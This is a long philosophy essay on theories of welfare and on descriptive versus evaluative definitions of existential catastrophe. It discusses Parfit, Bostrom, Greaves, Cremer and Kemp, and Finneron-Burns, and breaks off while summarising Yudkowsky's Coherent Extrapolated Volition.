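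In Parfit's more troublesome case, somebody offers to inject you with an addictive drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. The drug brings no pleasure, and going without it soon becomes very painful, but you will always have plenty. Suppose each morning's desire has a strength of 10 and your desire not to be an addict has a strength of 100. After a year, you have fulfilled desires with a total strength of 3,650 and frustrated one with a strength of 100. If welfare is the total strength of your fulfilled desires minus that of your frustrated ones, the injection has made your life much better, which is hard to believe.

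Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are preferences about one's life as a whole or some large part of it. You would prefer not to live as an addict, and on this view that is the preference that counts. Heathwood objects that some people never think about their lives as a whole, and that animals can't, yet their lives can surely go well or badly. Plant raised a different problem, which Moorhouse and colleagues report. If only the desires you choose to have about your life matter, you can make your life go as well as possible by choosing desires that are trivially easy to fulfil. Heathwood suggests counting only desires whose objects really appeal to the person, and not mere urges to go and get something, which is what the addict's morning desire looks like.

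Neither repair deals with the case of a man, invented by the philosopher John Rawls, who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics but prefers to count grass. Some desire theorists add that only the desires of a fully informed person count, but this man is fully informed. Others accept that counting grass is best for him, and add that we can still criticise his choice on other grounds. One might also reply that real people who knew the facts would never want anything so pointless. Parfit doesn't think that is an adequate defence, because anyone who agrees that the theory gives the wrong answer in an imaginary case has already rejected it.

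According to desire theory, a future is good when what its inhabitants get closely matches what they want, whatever that is. One can produce this match by changing what they get or what they want. Heathwood mentions people who adapt their preferences to a predicament they can't escape, and people whom subliminal advertising has brainwashed into wanting some silly gadget. In these cases a desire theorist can at least try to appeal to what the person wanted before. But if a permanent regime designed its subjects from the start to find obedience deeply appealing and want nothing else, they would have no earlier desires. A simple desire theorist would have to say that their lives were going very well.

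### Objective list theory

Objective list theorists say that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not people want or enjoy them. Parfit's examples of good things include moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, being a good parent, knowledge, and awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include being deceived or betrayed, losing one's liberty or dignity, and enjoying sadistic pleasure.

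An objective list theory gives the answer most people expect in the cases that trouble the other theories. The man in the tank lacks knowledge and achieves nothing, and the same is more or less true of the grass-counter. The theory also seems to get the order of explanation right. A desire theorist has to say that being deceived is bad for me because I don't want it, whereas an objective list theorist says that I don't want it because it is bad for me. Crisp finds the second more plausible, and quotes Aristotle's remark that desire follows opinion. People want to write a great novel, for example, because they think it would be a good thing to have done.

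Moorhouse and colleagues ask what the items on the list have in common. A shared feature could replace the list, but without one it is unclear why these items are on it and not others. Some philosophers answer that each item perfects human nature, in which case the list would need rethinking for beings with a different nature. Others see nothing wrong with a list, because hedonists and desire theorists also have to rely on reflective judgement and happen to end up with one item.

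Many people are more worried by the idea that something could be good for a person who gets nothing out of it. Imagine a scholar who knows a great deal, has devoted friends, and finds all of it tedious. One could answer that his life has still gone well, and that a theory may be both élitist and true. Parfit suggests a compromise. Some hedonists ask whether knowledge would still be good if it brought no enjoyment and nobody wanted it. They answer no, and conclude that only the enjoyment had value all along. Parfit points out that this assumes the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose instead that the value of a life is its knowledge multiplied by its enjoyment. A life with 10 of each is then worth 100, and taking away either the enjoyment or the knowledge leaves it worth nothing. On a view like this, what is good for someone is having knowledge, love and the rest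 *while strongly wanting them*. Such theories are called hybrids, and according to Woodard's *Hybrid Theories*, a number of prominent philosophers have come to regard them as among the most promising.

A good future would then need several things at once, and on a hybrid theory its inhabitants would also have to appreciate them. But a list without weights is hard to use for measuring a catastrophe. If one disaster ends scientific discovery and another makes people incapable of friendship, we can't work out which is worse just from knowing that both goods are on the list. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whose view Crisp discusses, doubts that any theory will settle how such goods compare, because so much depends on context. Crisp replies that people do compare them, for example when they decide whether to take a highly paid job far from their friends. Such rough comparisons may be enough to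 rank disasters that differ greatly, but not to determine whether a loss comes to 85% or 95%. Naming an objective list theory therefore makes "most of the value" measurable only if one also specifies some weights.

### Agreement today, divergence later

In ordinary life, people can usually ignore the differences between the three theories of welfare. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, notes that the theories give fairly similar advice today about how to improve people's lives. Money, education and health help people get almost anything that might be good for them, and the objective goods that people say they want mostly seem to make them happier as well. There are already small differences, however. Moorhouse and colleagues cite evidence that a high income does more for people's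 overall satisfaction with their lives, which is roughly what a global desire theorist would measure, than for how happy they feel from moment to moment. But a person who is happy, successful, wise and loved is doing well on every plausible theory.

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this agreement is an accident of our circumstances. A civilisation able to design new kinds of beings could separate things that now go together. It might create beings who live in constant bliss without knowledge, friendship or beauty, or beings who get everything they want but feel very little.

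The essay contrasts two futures. In one, the world is full of "happiness machines" that experience bliss but have no meaningful autonomy and never grow. On an objective list theory, this future might have lost almost everything of value. In the other, people strive and achieve things, understand the world, appreciate beauty and enjoy each other's company. If conscious experience is all that matters, this second future might be a tremendous waste, because the same resources could have supported happiness machines. A desire theorist can't choose between the two without knowing what the inhabitants want. If the machines want only bliss, their desires are fully satisfied, while the people in the other future probably still have unmet desires.

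The choice of welfare theory changes which events count as existential catastrophes. If happiness machines would otherwise become common, a permanent worldwide ban on them might be an existential catastrophe according to hedonism, but might prevent one according to an objective list theory. Two people who hold these different theories could therefore try to stop each other even if they agree on every fact about the machines and on the definition of existential catastrophe.

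A footnote in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* suggests why theories of welfare that agree about nearly every life anyone has lived disagree so completely about these. Philosophers judge a theory partly by whether it fits people's intuitions about practical cases, and those intuitions are fairly uniform because similar evolutionary and competitive pressures shaped them. The theories that became popular are therefore the ones that fit. But there are many elegant ways to extend the same intuitions to new cases, just as many curves can pass through the same few points and take very different values elsewhere.

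Three simple curves show how this can happen:

- y = x
- y = x + x(x − 1)(x − 2)/10
- y = x − x(x − 1)(x − 2)/10

The straight line and the two bent curves all pass through the same points at x = 0, 1 and 2. Between 0 and 2, both curves stay within 0.04 of the line, so someone with slightly imprecise measurements couldn't tell the three apart. At x = 10, the line is at 10 and the curves are at 82 and −62. More measurements between 0 and 2 would have to be very precise to show which of the three was right. Careful thought about ordinary lives may be similarly poor evidence about the welfare of a happiness machine.

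The comparison supports naming a theory, because it undermines the hope that people with different values will agree in practice about what to prevent. They may well agree about engineered pandemics, but they have no reason to expect agreement about futures full of designed beings, where much of the future's value could lie. The comparison also makes it harder to be confident in any theory one names. The experience machine and the grass-counter are attempts to judge theories by cases far from ordinary life, where experience has done the least to test our intuitions.

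A future in which people know and love things, enjoy them, and want to live that way may do fairly well on all three theories. The theories would still give different answers about how far it fell short of the best possible future.

### Whether to commit to a theory

The obvious objection to naming a theory is that nobody knows which one to name. Parfit found it striking that many philosophers have been convinced hedonists while many others have been just as convinced that hedonism is a gross mistake. He declined to choose between the theories. Crisp describes the grass-counter as a case of philosophical "bedrock", where people will go on disagreeing about whether counting grass is best for her. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* disputes even the division into three kinds of theory and proposes a more expansive classification.

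But leaving "value" open doesn't remove this disagreement. Anyone who says that a particular dictatorship would destroy most of the future's value is relying on some view of what its subjects would be missing. If they state that view, other people can check the reasoning and see whether the conclusion holds on a different one. An analyst could estimate the loss on hedonism, then on desire theory, then on a particular objective list, and report whether the ranking of two disasters changes. This is a good argument for stating a theory whenever one makes a comparison, but a much weaker one for writing a single theory into the definition of existential catastrophe, because everyone who rejects the theory would then have to reject the definition too.

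A wrong choice might also be impossible to undo. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the first settlers of other star systems could capture nearly all the resources that will ever be available to us, so their moral errors might last. If they filled those systems with happiness machines and hedonism was false, there might be no resources left to try again. The inhabitants might never notice the mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people could engineer their own preferences, and their children's, to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre" circumstances.

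Defenders of naming a theory can reply that the danger comes from acting on a false theory, and that people who never state their theory can do that just as easily. Settlers who have no view about welfare will still create beings of some kind. Forethought accepts that often no option guarantees a great outcome on most reasonable moral views. Holding a theory of welfare also doesn't commit anyone to imposing it. As Crisp notes, someone could hold a highly élitist view of what is good for people and still forbid all paternalistic interference.

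That last reply is right but incomplete. A definition of existential catastrophe has more practical influence than a theory of welfare in a philosophy book, because people use the definition to decide what they must make almost any sacrifice to prevent. If it named hedonism, they would have a strong reason to oppose whatever blocked happiness machines. Anyone who names a theory for this purpose should therefore say how they would revise it and be wary of irreversible steps that are good only if the theory is true.

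### Goods that are nobody's welfare

Even the correct theory of welfare might leave out something that matters. Welfarism is the view that well-being is the only thing that ultimately matters, and one can doubt it without doubting any particular account of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a world that contains only a stunning painting by Vermeer. If the painting is beautiful even with nobody there to see it, that world seems to contain something valuable, although nothing in it is good *for* anyone.

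The same question arises on a larger scale with nature. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that some environmentalists might think the only good outcome is to keep most of the accessible universe as an eternal nature preserve. Others would say that a planet of flourishing lives is better than the barren rock it replaces, and that the preserve would waste most of the future's potential value. On a welfarist value function, the environmentalists' future scores close to zero because it has so few inhabitants, and settling the galaxy could never count as a catastrophe because it spoiled the galaxy.

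Justice is harder to classify. The essay describes a possible future in which humans own vast numbers of digital beings who enjoy their lives and want to do their work. Owning a being with moral status might be wrong in itself, and the inequality between owners and owned might be unjust, even if none of them would be better off under another arrangement. Crisp gives the example of punishing people because they deserve it, and someone who thinks justice requires this even when it harms them and benefits nobody cannot be a welfarist.

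Welfarists can reply that beauty matters because of what it does for those who see it, and awareness of beauty is already on Parfit's list. They can also interpret concern for equality as concern for helping people who are worse off, and point out that many rights are rights to things that are good for people, such as freedom. These replies account for much of what people value about art and justice, but welfarists still have to say that the beauty of a painting nobody sees is worth nothing.

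One can also accept the objection and use a value function that includes beauty, untouched nature or justice along with welfare, as Greaves's footnote allows. The main cases she lists would still qualify because they involve enormous losses of welfare. The addition makes the most difference to futures that are full of happy people but lack one of these other goods. Anyone who includes untouched nature, for example, must also decide how much happiness an untouched galaxy is worth, which a theory of welfare can't determine.

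## The case for a definition without value judgements

Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will kill everyone without deciding how much happiness an untouched galaxy is worth. Some people want to define existential catastrophe so that every case can be studied this way. A descriptive definition would identify existential catastrophes from facts alone, such as how many people survive, for how long, and with what technology. It would be a separate question whether those events are bad, and how bad.

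### Bostrom's four classes

About half of Bostrom's definition is already descriptive. He sorts existential catastrophes using the idea of technological maturity, which a civilisation reaches when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. By "humanity" he means all intelligent life that originates on Earth. He distinguishes four classes:

- Human extinction, in which humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity.
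- Permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse for good, go through endless cycles of collapse and recovery, or level off.
- Flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had, and can't put this right.
- Subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them permanently.

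Bostrom says that extinction and stagnation are specified by "purely descriptive criteria". Even "premature" has a factual meaning here, since an extinction is premature if it happens before technological maturity. Historians and engineers might disagree about whether a lost civilisation had reached that stage, but they wouldn't need to judge whether the civilisation was good.

Flawed realisation and subsequent ruination both require a value judgement. One of Bostrom's examples of flawed realisation is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that have replaced biological minds but have no conscious experience. We can describe this future without judging it, but to call it flawed we have to think that consciousness matters. Bostrom doesn't count humanity's end in the heat death of the universe as subsequent ruination if humanity has by then realised a reasonably large part of its potential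 for desirable development. To apply that test, we have to judge which development was desirable.

This mixture is why he makes the comparison with "democracy". A country might hold fair elections but deny the vote to a tenth of its adults. Anyone can count the excluded adults, but deciding whether the country is still a democracy requires a view about why voting matters. Someone who wants a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe wants every case to be as much a matter of fact as extinction and stagnation are.

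### Disagreement under either kind of definition

Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested in correspondence with Greaves that a purely descriptive definition of existential risk might have advantages. She considers two. Some scientific settings discourage explicitly evaluative language, so researchers there might find existential risk easier to discuss if its definition didn't mention value. A descriptive definition also works differently among people who disagree about what is valuable.

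Greaves thinks scientists do not need a descriptive definition. They can use the evaluative concept to decide which events are worth studying, and then study those events in more neutral terms. Her example is lock-in caused by artificial intelligence, where some arrangement of power becomes effectively permanent. A research group could estimate the chance that a single government will rule the whole world for a thousand years without having to say whether that would be an existential catastrophe.

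Disagreement about values is harder to deal with. Suppose technology levels off for good near its present level, and people live comfortably until Earth becomes uninhabitable. Without this plateau, humanity would certainly have reached technological maturity. Imagine two people who both value the mature future at 100 and immediate extinction at 0. The first values the plateau at 1, because it rules out nearly everything she hopes technology will do for people. The second values it at 95, because he thinks people can already have almost everything that makes life good. The fractions of expected value lost are

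(100 − 1) / (100 − 0) = 99% for the first person, and

(100 − 95) / (100 − 0) = 5% for the second.

If they define an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys at least 90% of expected value, they agree that any existential catastrophe would be an enormous loss but disagree about whether the plateau is one. If they use Bostrom's descriptive class of permanent stagnation, they agree that the plateau is an existential catastrophe, but the second person thinks it is a mild one. The gap between 99% and 5% remains under both definitions. Greaves concludes that people with different values will disagree either about which events are existential catastrophes or about how bad they are, and she finds neither kind of disagreement clearly better for discussion.

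A descriptive definition lets us tell whether experts who give different probabilities of existential catastrophe disagree about the facts. If one puts the risk at 10% and another at 30%, the difference might otherwise come only from their unstated ideas of value. But we can get the same benefit by asking both experts about particular events, as Greaves recommends. A descriptive definition also makes the term harder to use for setting priorities, because the man who values the plateau at 95 has little reason to make sacrifices to prevent it, whatever we call it.

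### Describing the cases that matter

Greaves sees more promise in a compromise that starts with an evaluative definition and replaces or supplements some of the evaluative words with a description of the cases one believes are important in practice. For example, she requires that the loss be permanent. This excludes the sadist's short-lived torture, but the exclusion matters little because nobody expects such a sadist. One could also require that the catastrophe be irreversible, or that it result from badly managed new technology.

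Each condition gives the reader a better idea of what to look for, but makes the definition more complicated and narrows the range of cases it covers. The conditions also depend on their author's beliefs about facts and values. Someone with different beliefs may find that the definition leaves out some of the worst events.

A permanent dictatorship is surprisingly hard to describe without value judgements. "One government rules everybody permanently" would include a gentle world federation. Adding "oppressive" brings back a value judgement. "Imprisons its critics" is factual, but it excludes a regime that drugs its subjects so thoroughly that it has no critics. A hedonist might not mind that exclusion, but someone who thinks knowledge and freedom are good in themselves would strongly object. Whoever writes the definition has to choose between these views, and readers may not be able to tell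 from the wording that there was a choice.

Greaves runs into a similar difficulty when she looks for the best definition based on extinction. She starts with "the extinction of the human species" and adds "premature" because humanity is bound to die out eventually. She then replaces the human species with intelligent, sentient life, because it need not be a loss if humans evolved into a new species with the same morally important abilities. The survivors might live on other planets, so the definition shouldn't require them to be on Earth. But the survival of unrelated aliens wouldn't make our extinction any less of a catastrophe, so she requires that the life originate on Earth. She arrives at "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

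Greaves classes definitions of this kind as purely descriptive, and says that no other existing definition of existential catastrophe is. But she chose "intelligent" and "sentient" by asking what makes humans morally special. She answered that humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being, and that their intelligence has let them increase their numbers and raise their living standards, and may one day let them settle space. The description can also fail to match the values behind it. In a footnote, she imagines that machines without sentience replace humanity and then create many other beings who live very well. The machines' takeover would count as an extinction, though by her own standard it need not be a catastrophe. She does end up rejecting the definition, but because it is too narrow.

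### Whether the popular definitions are neutral

Some critics want a more factual definition because they think the existing ones serve a particular ideal. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, call this ideal the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three beliefs. Transhumanists see value in exploring ways of living that go beyond human biology. Total utilitarians want to maximise the sum of well-being. Strong longtermists think we may sometimes be obliged to choose whatever is best for the far future. Beard and Torres's history of the field, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, likewise describes the first wave of research as explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian.

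Cremer and Kemp argue that few people hold all of these beliefs. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, roughly the view that only outcomes make actions right or wrong, and only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. They argue that it is undemocratic and risky for a field that speaks for all of humanity to depend on these beliefs, but they don't infer that the beliefs are false.

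Cremer and Kemp's most striking example is from permanent stagnation, one of Bostrom's descriptive classes. If people lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years but made no major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone in the near future. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find it strange to group the two together.

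Bostrom can answer part of this. For him, a mature civilisation only has to be able to develop all its technology easily and quickly if it decides to, so people who could do this but chose to live simply would not have stagnated. He objects to permanently losing this capability, because a mature civilisation could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. He adds that a stagnant humanity might not outlive the Earth.

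These are good reasons to use technological maturity as the standard if one thinks that more good lives make the future better, but there is much less reason to use it otherwise. Choosing a criterion can therefore require a controversial value judgement even when applying it requires none.

Bostrom's commitment is at least visible, and Cremer and Kemp give him credit for this because readers can reject a value they can see. They are more suspicious of definitions that leave "value" or "potential" undefined. They accept that such definitions are neutral in theory, but argue that the people who use them assume the same ideal in practice. The last chapter of Ord's *The Precipice*, for instance, gives a lot of attention to human enhancement and space settlement. Cremer and Kemp also object that he counts a collapse without recovery as a catastrophe, but doesn't explain why humanity needs agriculture,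 cities or states to fulfil its potential. Someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not find a future without industry abhorrent.

The best reply is that this is a criticism of how Ord applies his definition. Someone who believes hunter-gatherers can have everything worth having could adopt the same definition and still deny that a permanent return to foraging would destroy humanity's potential. Ord could also defend his verdict without appealing to transhumanism, since foragers can't deflect asteroids and their way of life would probably end sooner.

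That reply doesn't help a reader who sees only a number. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp report that the media have repeatedly presented this as the chance of extinction. Even a reader who knows that the two are different can't tell from the number which futures Ord counted as catastrophes even though humanity survives. But Ord could list those futures without changing his definition.

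Cremer and Kemp also think it is circular for Ord to put safety before the long reflection, because we would need to know what our potential is before we could know that it is safe. They accept that some threats are clear anyway, since almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and an asteroid strike could remove many plausibly good futures at once. But they doubt that this is true of much else. A transhumanist sees slower technological progress as a threat to humanity's potential, while others see faster progress as the threat. Ord can't treat both as threats and remain neutral, so his first phase is clearly defined mainly for extinction.

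Cremer and Kemp propose splitting the field into four subjects. Scientists would study what contributes to human extinction and, separately, what contributes to global catastrophes in general. Philosophers would study whether extinction is good or bad and, separately, which forms of society are good or bad. Cremer and Kemp think risk analysis will always be partly subjective, so they don't expect the science to become free of values, but they think it can be made more objective.

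In practice this is close to Greaves's advice to study particular events in factual terms. But Greaves still wants a single term for everything about as bad as extinction, while Cremer and Kemp think some scholars may prefer to study only extinction. That narrower focus would make those scholars' results easier to check. However, anyone dividing a budget between preventing pandemics and preventing a permanent dictatorship would still have to judge how bad the dictatorship would be.

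An earlier paper, Torres's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015), goes further and calls Bostrom's 2002 definition "thoroughly normative", meaning that it depends on value judgements throughout, though Torres adds that this isn't necessarily a bad thing. The definition leaves unclear whether intelligent life would have survived if a volcanic winter killed every human but spared the chimpanzees. It also leaves unclear who decides what counts as intelligent life's potential. An anarcho-primitivist might say that life will reach its full potential when humans go back to hunting and gathering.

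Calling the definition "thoroughly" evaluative is too strong. The chimpanzee example shows that "intelligent" is vague, not that it is evaluative. Bostrom addresses this vagueness in a later paper by suggesting that intelligent life is life capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. Torres is right that pointing to facts can't settle what counts as "potential". But the four classes allow an anarcho-primitivist to agree that humanity has stagnated permanently and still consider that a good outcome.

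### What has to survive

The most natural descriptive definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of our species. Torres tests it with a case in which humans evolve over millions of years into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic species. Under this definition, that is an existential catastrophe because *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, even though the outcome seems good.

Bostrom's broader definition of humanity avoids this result, but Torres also has a counterexample to that definition. Suppose someone uploads a religious extremist's mind to a computer. The upload copies itself, and the copies create superintelligent beings with the same extreme beliefs, who kill all humans, settle the cosmos and flourish. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and is flourishing, so on Bostrom's definition there seems to have been no existential catastrophe. Torres tentatively suggests protecting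 our current population or any future population "that we care about". This handles both cases, but it makes the definition evaluative again.

One could instead say that the extremist's descendants committed the worst mass murder in history but did not cause an existential catastrophe. Anyone who finds that unacceptable probably cares about something besides the survival of intelligence.

In her paper *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns argues that our idea of what humanity is often depends on what we value about it. Biologists consider a species extinct when its last member dies. This definition is easy to apply to humans, but she doubts that it captures what people want to preserve. If a catastrophe left one man and one woman who could feed themselves but never rebuild the population, their happiness would hardly reassure people who worry about extinction.

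In another of her cases, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, so humans live on without complex language, art or science. In a third, everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government. In a fourth, uploaded minds or conscious artificial intelligences replace humans and carry on with science, culture and enjoyable lives.

Finneron-Burns concludes that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and that it has ended if any of these disappears. The table applies her definition and three others to some of these cases, and to Bostrom's machines without consciousness. "Ended" means that humanity, or whatever replaces it in the definition, no longer exists.

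| | Last *Homo sapiens* dies | Bostrom: no intelligent life from Earth | Greaves: no intelligent, sentient life from Earth | Finneron-Burns: no flourishing, reasoning humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious machines replace humans | Ended | Survives | Survives | Ended |
| Unconscious machines replace humans | Ended | Survives | Ended | Ended |
| A virus destroys human reason | Survives | Ended | Ended | Ended |
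| Every human life is wretched | Survives | Survives | Survives | Ended |

No two definitions agree on all four cases. One could apply any of them, except Finneron-Burns's, which mentions flourishing, without judging what is good. But choosing between them requires deciding whether consciousness, reason or membership of our species is worth preserving.

Conscious machines are the hardest case. Ord would count them as part of humanity if they were moral agents, and Bostrom thinks that whether it would be good for our species to change into something else depends on what it became. Finneron-Burns quotes the philosopher Derek Shiller, who takes the more radical view that if artificial minds would live much better lives than we do, we should bring about our own extinction to free up resources for them. To explain why human bodies matter, she uses Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters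 from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. It may not matter from the cosmic point of view which species writes symphonies, but it matters to us because we feel a kinship with our own. On her account, a future of intelligent life without humans is no better than human extinction.

Her definition awkwardly implies that humanity could end while billions of people are still alive and miserable. It seems more natural to say that humanity has survived but lost what made its survival worth wanting. She notes this alternative when discussing the philosopher Johann Frick, who thinks we have reason to preserve humanity only in a flourishing state. She finds it unclear whether he thinks that humanity would end without flourishing or only lose its value. If we say it would only lose its value, we can keep the biologists' definition of human extinction, which is factual and is the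 one an epidemiologist needs. But we then can't tell from the definition whether an extinction with successors is worth preventing.

People who want to prevent extinction can therefore have opposite aims. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, points out that Greaves and MacAskill, in a joint paper, use "human" to include any descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours, even if they aren't biological. Someone who uses the word this way could work to replace *Homo sapiens* with such descendants and still sincerely say that human extinction must be avoided, which is also what people appalled by that project would say if they wanted to keep *Homo sapiens*. Bostrom's appeal to many ethical outlooks is most secure for events like a huge asteroid strike, which would leave no successors for people to disagree about.

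## What "whatever humans care about" refers to, and whether it settles what is good

Someone who wants conscious machines to replace our species and someone who is appalled by the idea can both say they are protecting what humans care about. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's phrase, whatever "we care about and want in the world", can mean at least three things: what people want now, what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, or what is worth wanting, whether or not anyone ever wants it.

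The choice among the three meanings usually makes no difference. For example, nearly everyone wants to avoid a huge asteroid strike, would still want to after long reflection, and is presumably right to want this. The choice does matter in futures where somebody has changed what people want.

### A contented world

Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people might engineer their preferences to suit mediocre circumstances. Suppose a world government does this to the next generation, so that every child grows up perfectly content with a safe, comfortable and very dull life. People eat the same meals, play the same few games and feel mild affection for their neighbours. Nobody investigates or creates anything, or misses doing so. The change is permanent, and without it humanity would have had a long future full of discovery, love and art, along with some frustration and grief.

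To judge the change by what people want, we have to decide which people. Suppose those alive before it value the future full of discovery at 100, the contented world at 5 and extinction at 0. The redesigned people love their own world and value it at 100. The other future looks exhausting to them, so they value it at 40, and they also put extinction at 0. If the earlier people's attitudes count, the fraction of value destroyed is

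(100 − 5) / (100 − 0) = 95%.

If the redesigned people's attitudes count, it is

(40 − 100) / (40 − 0) = −150%.

A negative loss is a gain, so the same event is an existential catastrophe by one generation's standards and a great success by the next generation's. Counting everybody doesn't solve this, because if the contented world lasts a thousand generations, its inhabitants will vastly outnumber the people who would have objected. Anyone able to create people could then make any future valuable by creating people who approve of it.

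Counting only what people want today would avoid this, but earlier generations could have done the same, and we should be glad they didn't. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an online encyclopedia entry, imagines ancient Greeks telling a superintelligent machine what to aim for, and suggests that they would have included a glorious death in battle. Forethought's essay on the far future warns that society might preserve the values of the early 21st century and miss the progress that long reflection would have brought, or that its values might drift until they were worthless. If what people want today is the only standard, we can't tell progress from drift, because both move away from it.

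Suppose instead that we ask what people would want after learning more and thinking harder. People alive before the change might come to see the contented world more favorably, perhaps because they had underestimated how much misery their own ambitions cause. But if the government did its work well, the redesigned people would still prefer the games, even after learning every fact about the science and art they are missing and thinking it over for as long as they like. So we still have to decide whose reflection counts.

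If the phrase refers to what is worth wanting, nobody's attitudes at any date decide what is good. The redesigned people's approval would be at most very poor evidence that their world was good, since the government would have produced the same approval however bad that world was. But to say how much value the change destroyed, we need a theory of what is worth wanting. A hedonist might think the contented world fairly good, while an objective list theorist would probably say it had lost nearly everything of value.

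### How the phrase differs from desire theory

Desire theory is easy to confuse with the definition because both make value depend on what people want. But desire theory is about what is good for a particular person, while "whatever we care about" is a standard for ranking whole outcomes. People care about many things that don't affect how well anyone's life goes.

Suppose a woman wants an uninhabited island to stay wild for the next million years. On the version of desire theory that counts only desires about one's own life, paving the island after her death isn't bad for her. It may not be bad for anyone else either. But she cares about the island, so if she is one of the people whose concerns define value, paving it is a loss.

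The two also use different people's desires. A desire theorist judges each life by the desires of the person living it, so on a simple version of the theory the redesigned people's lives go well. Someone who judges outcomes by what we care about can accept this and still say that most of the future's value has gone, because we care about discovery and they don't. Someone who cares only that people get what they want will agree with the desire theorist, but the phrase "whatever humans care about" doesn't imply that this is all we care about.

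Just as desire theory needs a way of adding up good and bad lives, "whatever humans care about" needs a way of combining the concerns of people who disagree. Majority voting doesn't always work. Suppose the world divides into three equal groups. The first prefers settling the galaxy to developing Earth, and developing Earth to leaving the universe wild. The second prefers Earth, then wilderness, then the galaxy. The third prefers wilderness, then the galaxy, then Earth. Two-thirds of people prefer the galaxy to Earth, two-thirds prefer Earth to wilderness, and two-thirds prefer wilderness to the galaxy. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century. No future comes out best, and one can't calculate expected value from a cyclical ranking. One would have to measure how strongly each person cares and compare that strength between people, and the phrase doesn't specify how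 to do so.

### Whether caring about something makes it good

Even a perfect method of combining people's concerns might tell us only what people care about, not whether it is good. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that "good" cannot mean the same as a description such as "pleasant" or "desired". Philosophers call his reasoning the open-question argument. Anyone who asks whether a bachelor is unmarried hasn't understood the word "bachelor", but someone who asks "People want this, but is it good?" has understood every word and is asking a real question. The question seems just as real about what people would want after reflection.

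Being able to ask sensibly whether what we would want after reflection is good doesn't show that the two are different. Someone who knew no chemistry could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, although it was H₂O all along. Being good might likewise turn out to be the same as being what we would want after reflection, even though this isn't obvious from the words. Arbital gives essentially this reply, and adds that it may take a great deal of argument to see that the two are the same.

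Several philosophers have argued that value depends on our attitudes. David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), proposed that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which are roughly that we imagine it as fully and vividly as possible. He took valuing something to be wanting to want it, so an addict who wishes the craving would go away wants the drug but doesn't value it. Sharon Street defends constructivism, the view that a judgement about value is true for someone if it follows from the rest of what that person values, together with the ordinary facts. One of her arguments is that natural selection shaped what we care about by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. If value were independent of all our attitudes, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that selection had pushed us towards it.

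The usual objection to such views is that they make value depend on the wrong thing. Street accepts that someone with perfectly consistent values who valued torture above all else would have reason to torture people. If value depends on our attitudes, changing them would also seem to change what is valuable. Arbital has the example of a pill that would make you think it right to murder children. It would be a mistake to conclude that taking the pill is harmless because the murders would then be right.

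Arbital's solution compares judging what is right to counting apples. A pill that makes you see seven apples on the table doesn't change how many are there. On this account, "right" refers to whatever your mind as it is now would arrive at after ideal reflection, and that stays the same even when you imagine having a different mind. Someone who takes a pill that changes what they want isn't mistaken about what is right, but simply wants something else.

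The contented world is like the pill case, but with a whole generation changed, so on Arbital's account the change doesn't make the dull life valuable. However, philosophers in the contented world could adopt the same account. By "right" they would mean whatever *their* minds would arrive at, and they would conclude that our restless future was the failure. Lewis also considered tying value to our actual dispositions, and thought that it made the worry harder to state without removing it. Arbital's account does at least let us condemn the contented world consistently, which is all that a definition for our own use needs.

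If Lewis or Street is right, "what we would want after reflection" is a theory of value, so a definition that uses it no longer leaves open what value is. The theory explains what makes things valuable but not which things are valuable. Reflection might lead us all to hedonism, for example, but we would still have to find out. Nobody can carry out the reflection in full, so in practice the question "is it good?" stays about as open as it was for Moore. The real disagreement with Lewis comes from people who think that even perfect reflection could miss the truth, and that Bostrom's genie could therefore ruin the future by granting a fully considered wish.

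What people want today does much less to settle what is good. Nobody on either side of this debate thinks that something is good merely because a majority would currently vote for it. If "whatever humans care about" means "whatever is worth caring about", the phrase doesn't help us determine what is good.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most detailed attempt to say what people would want after reflection is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky looks for a goal to give a superintelligent machine. It starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Someone who wants to help Fred won't simply hand him box A. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

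Yudkowsky extends this to all of humanity and to much larger questions. We should ask what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured in one another's company. He starts from everyone now alive and gives the machine's programmers no extra say. He also gives names to what could go wrong:

- *Spread* is unpredictability. Fred's reflection could go several ways, depending on chance.
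- *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred would complain if he got a banana and complain if he didn't.
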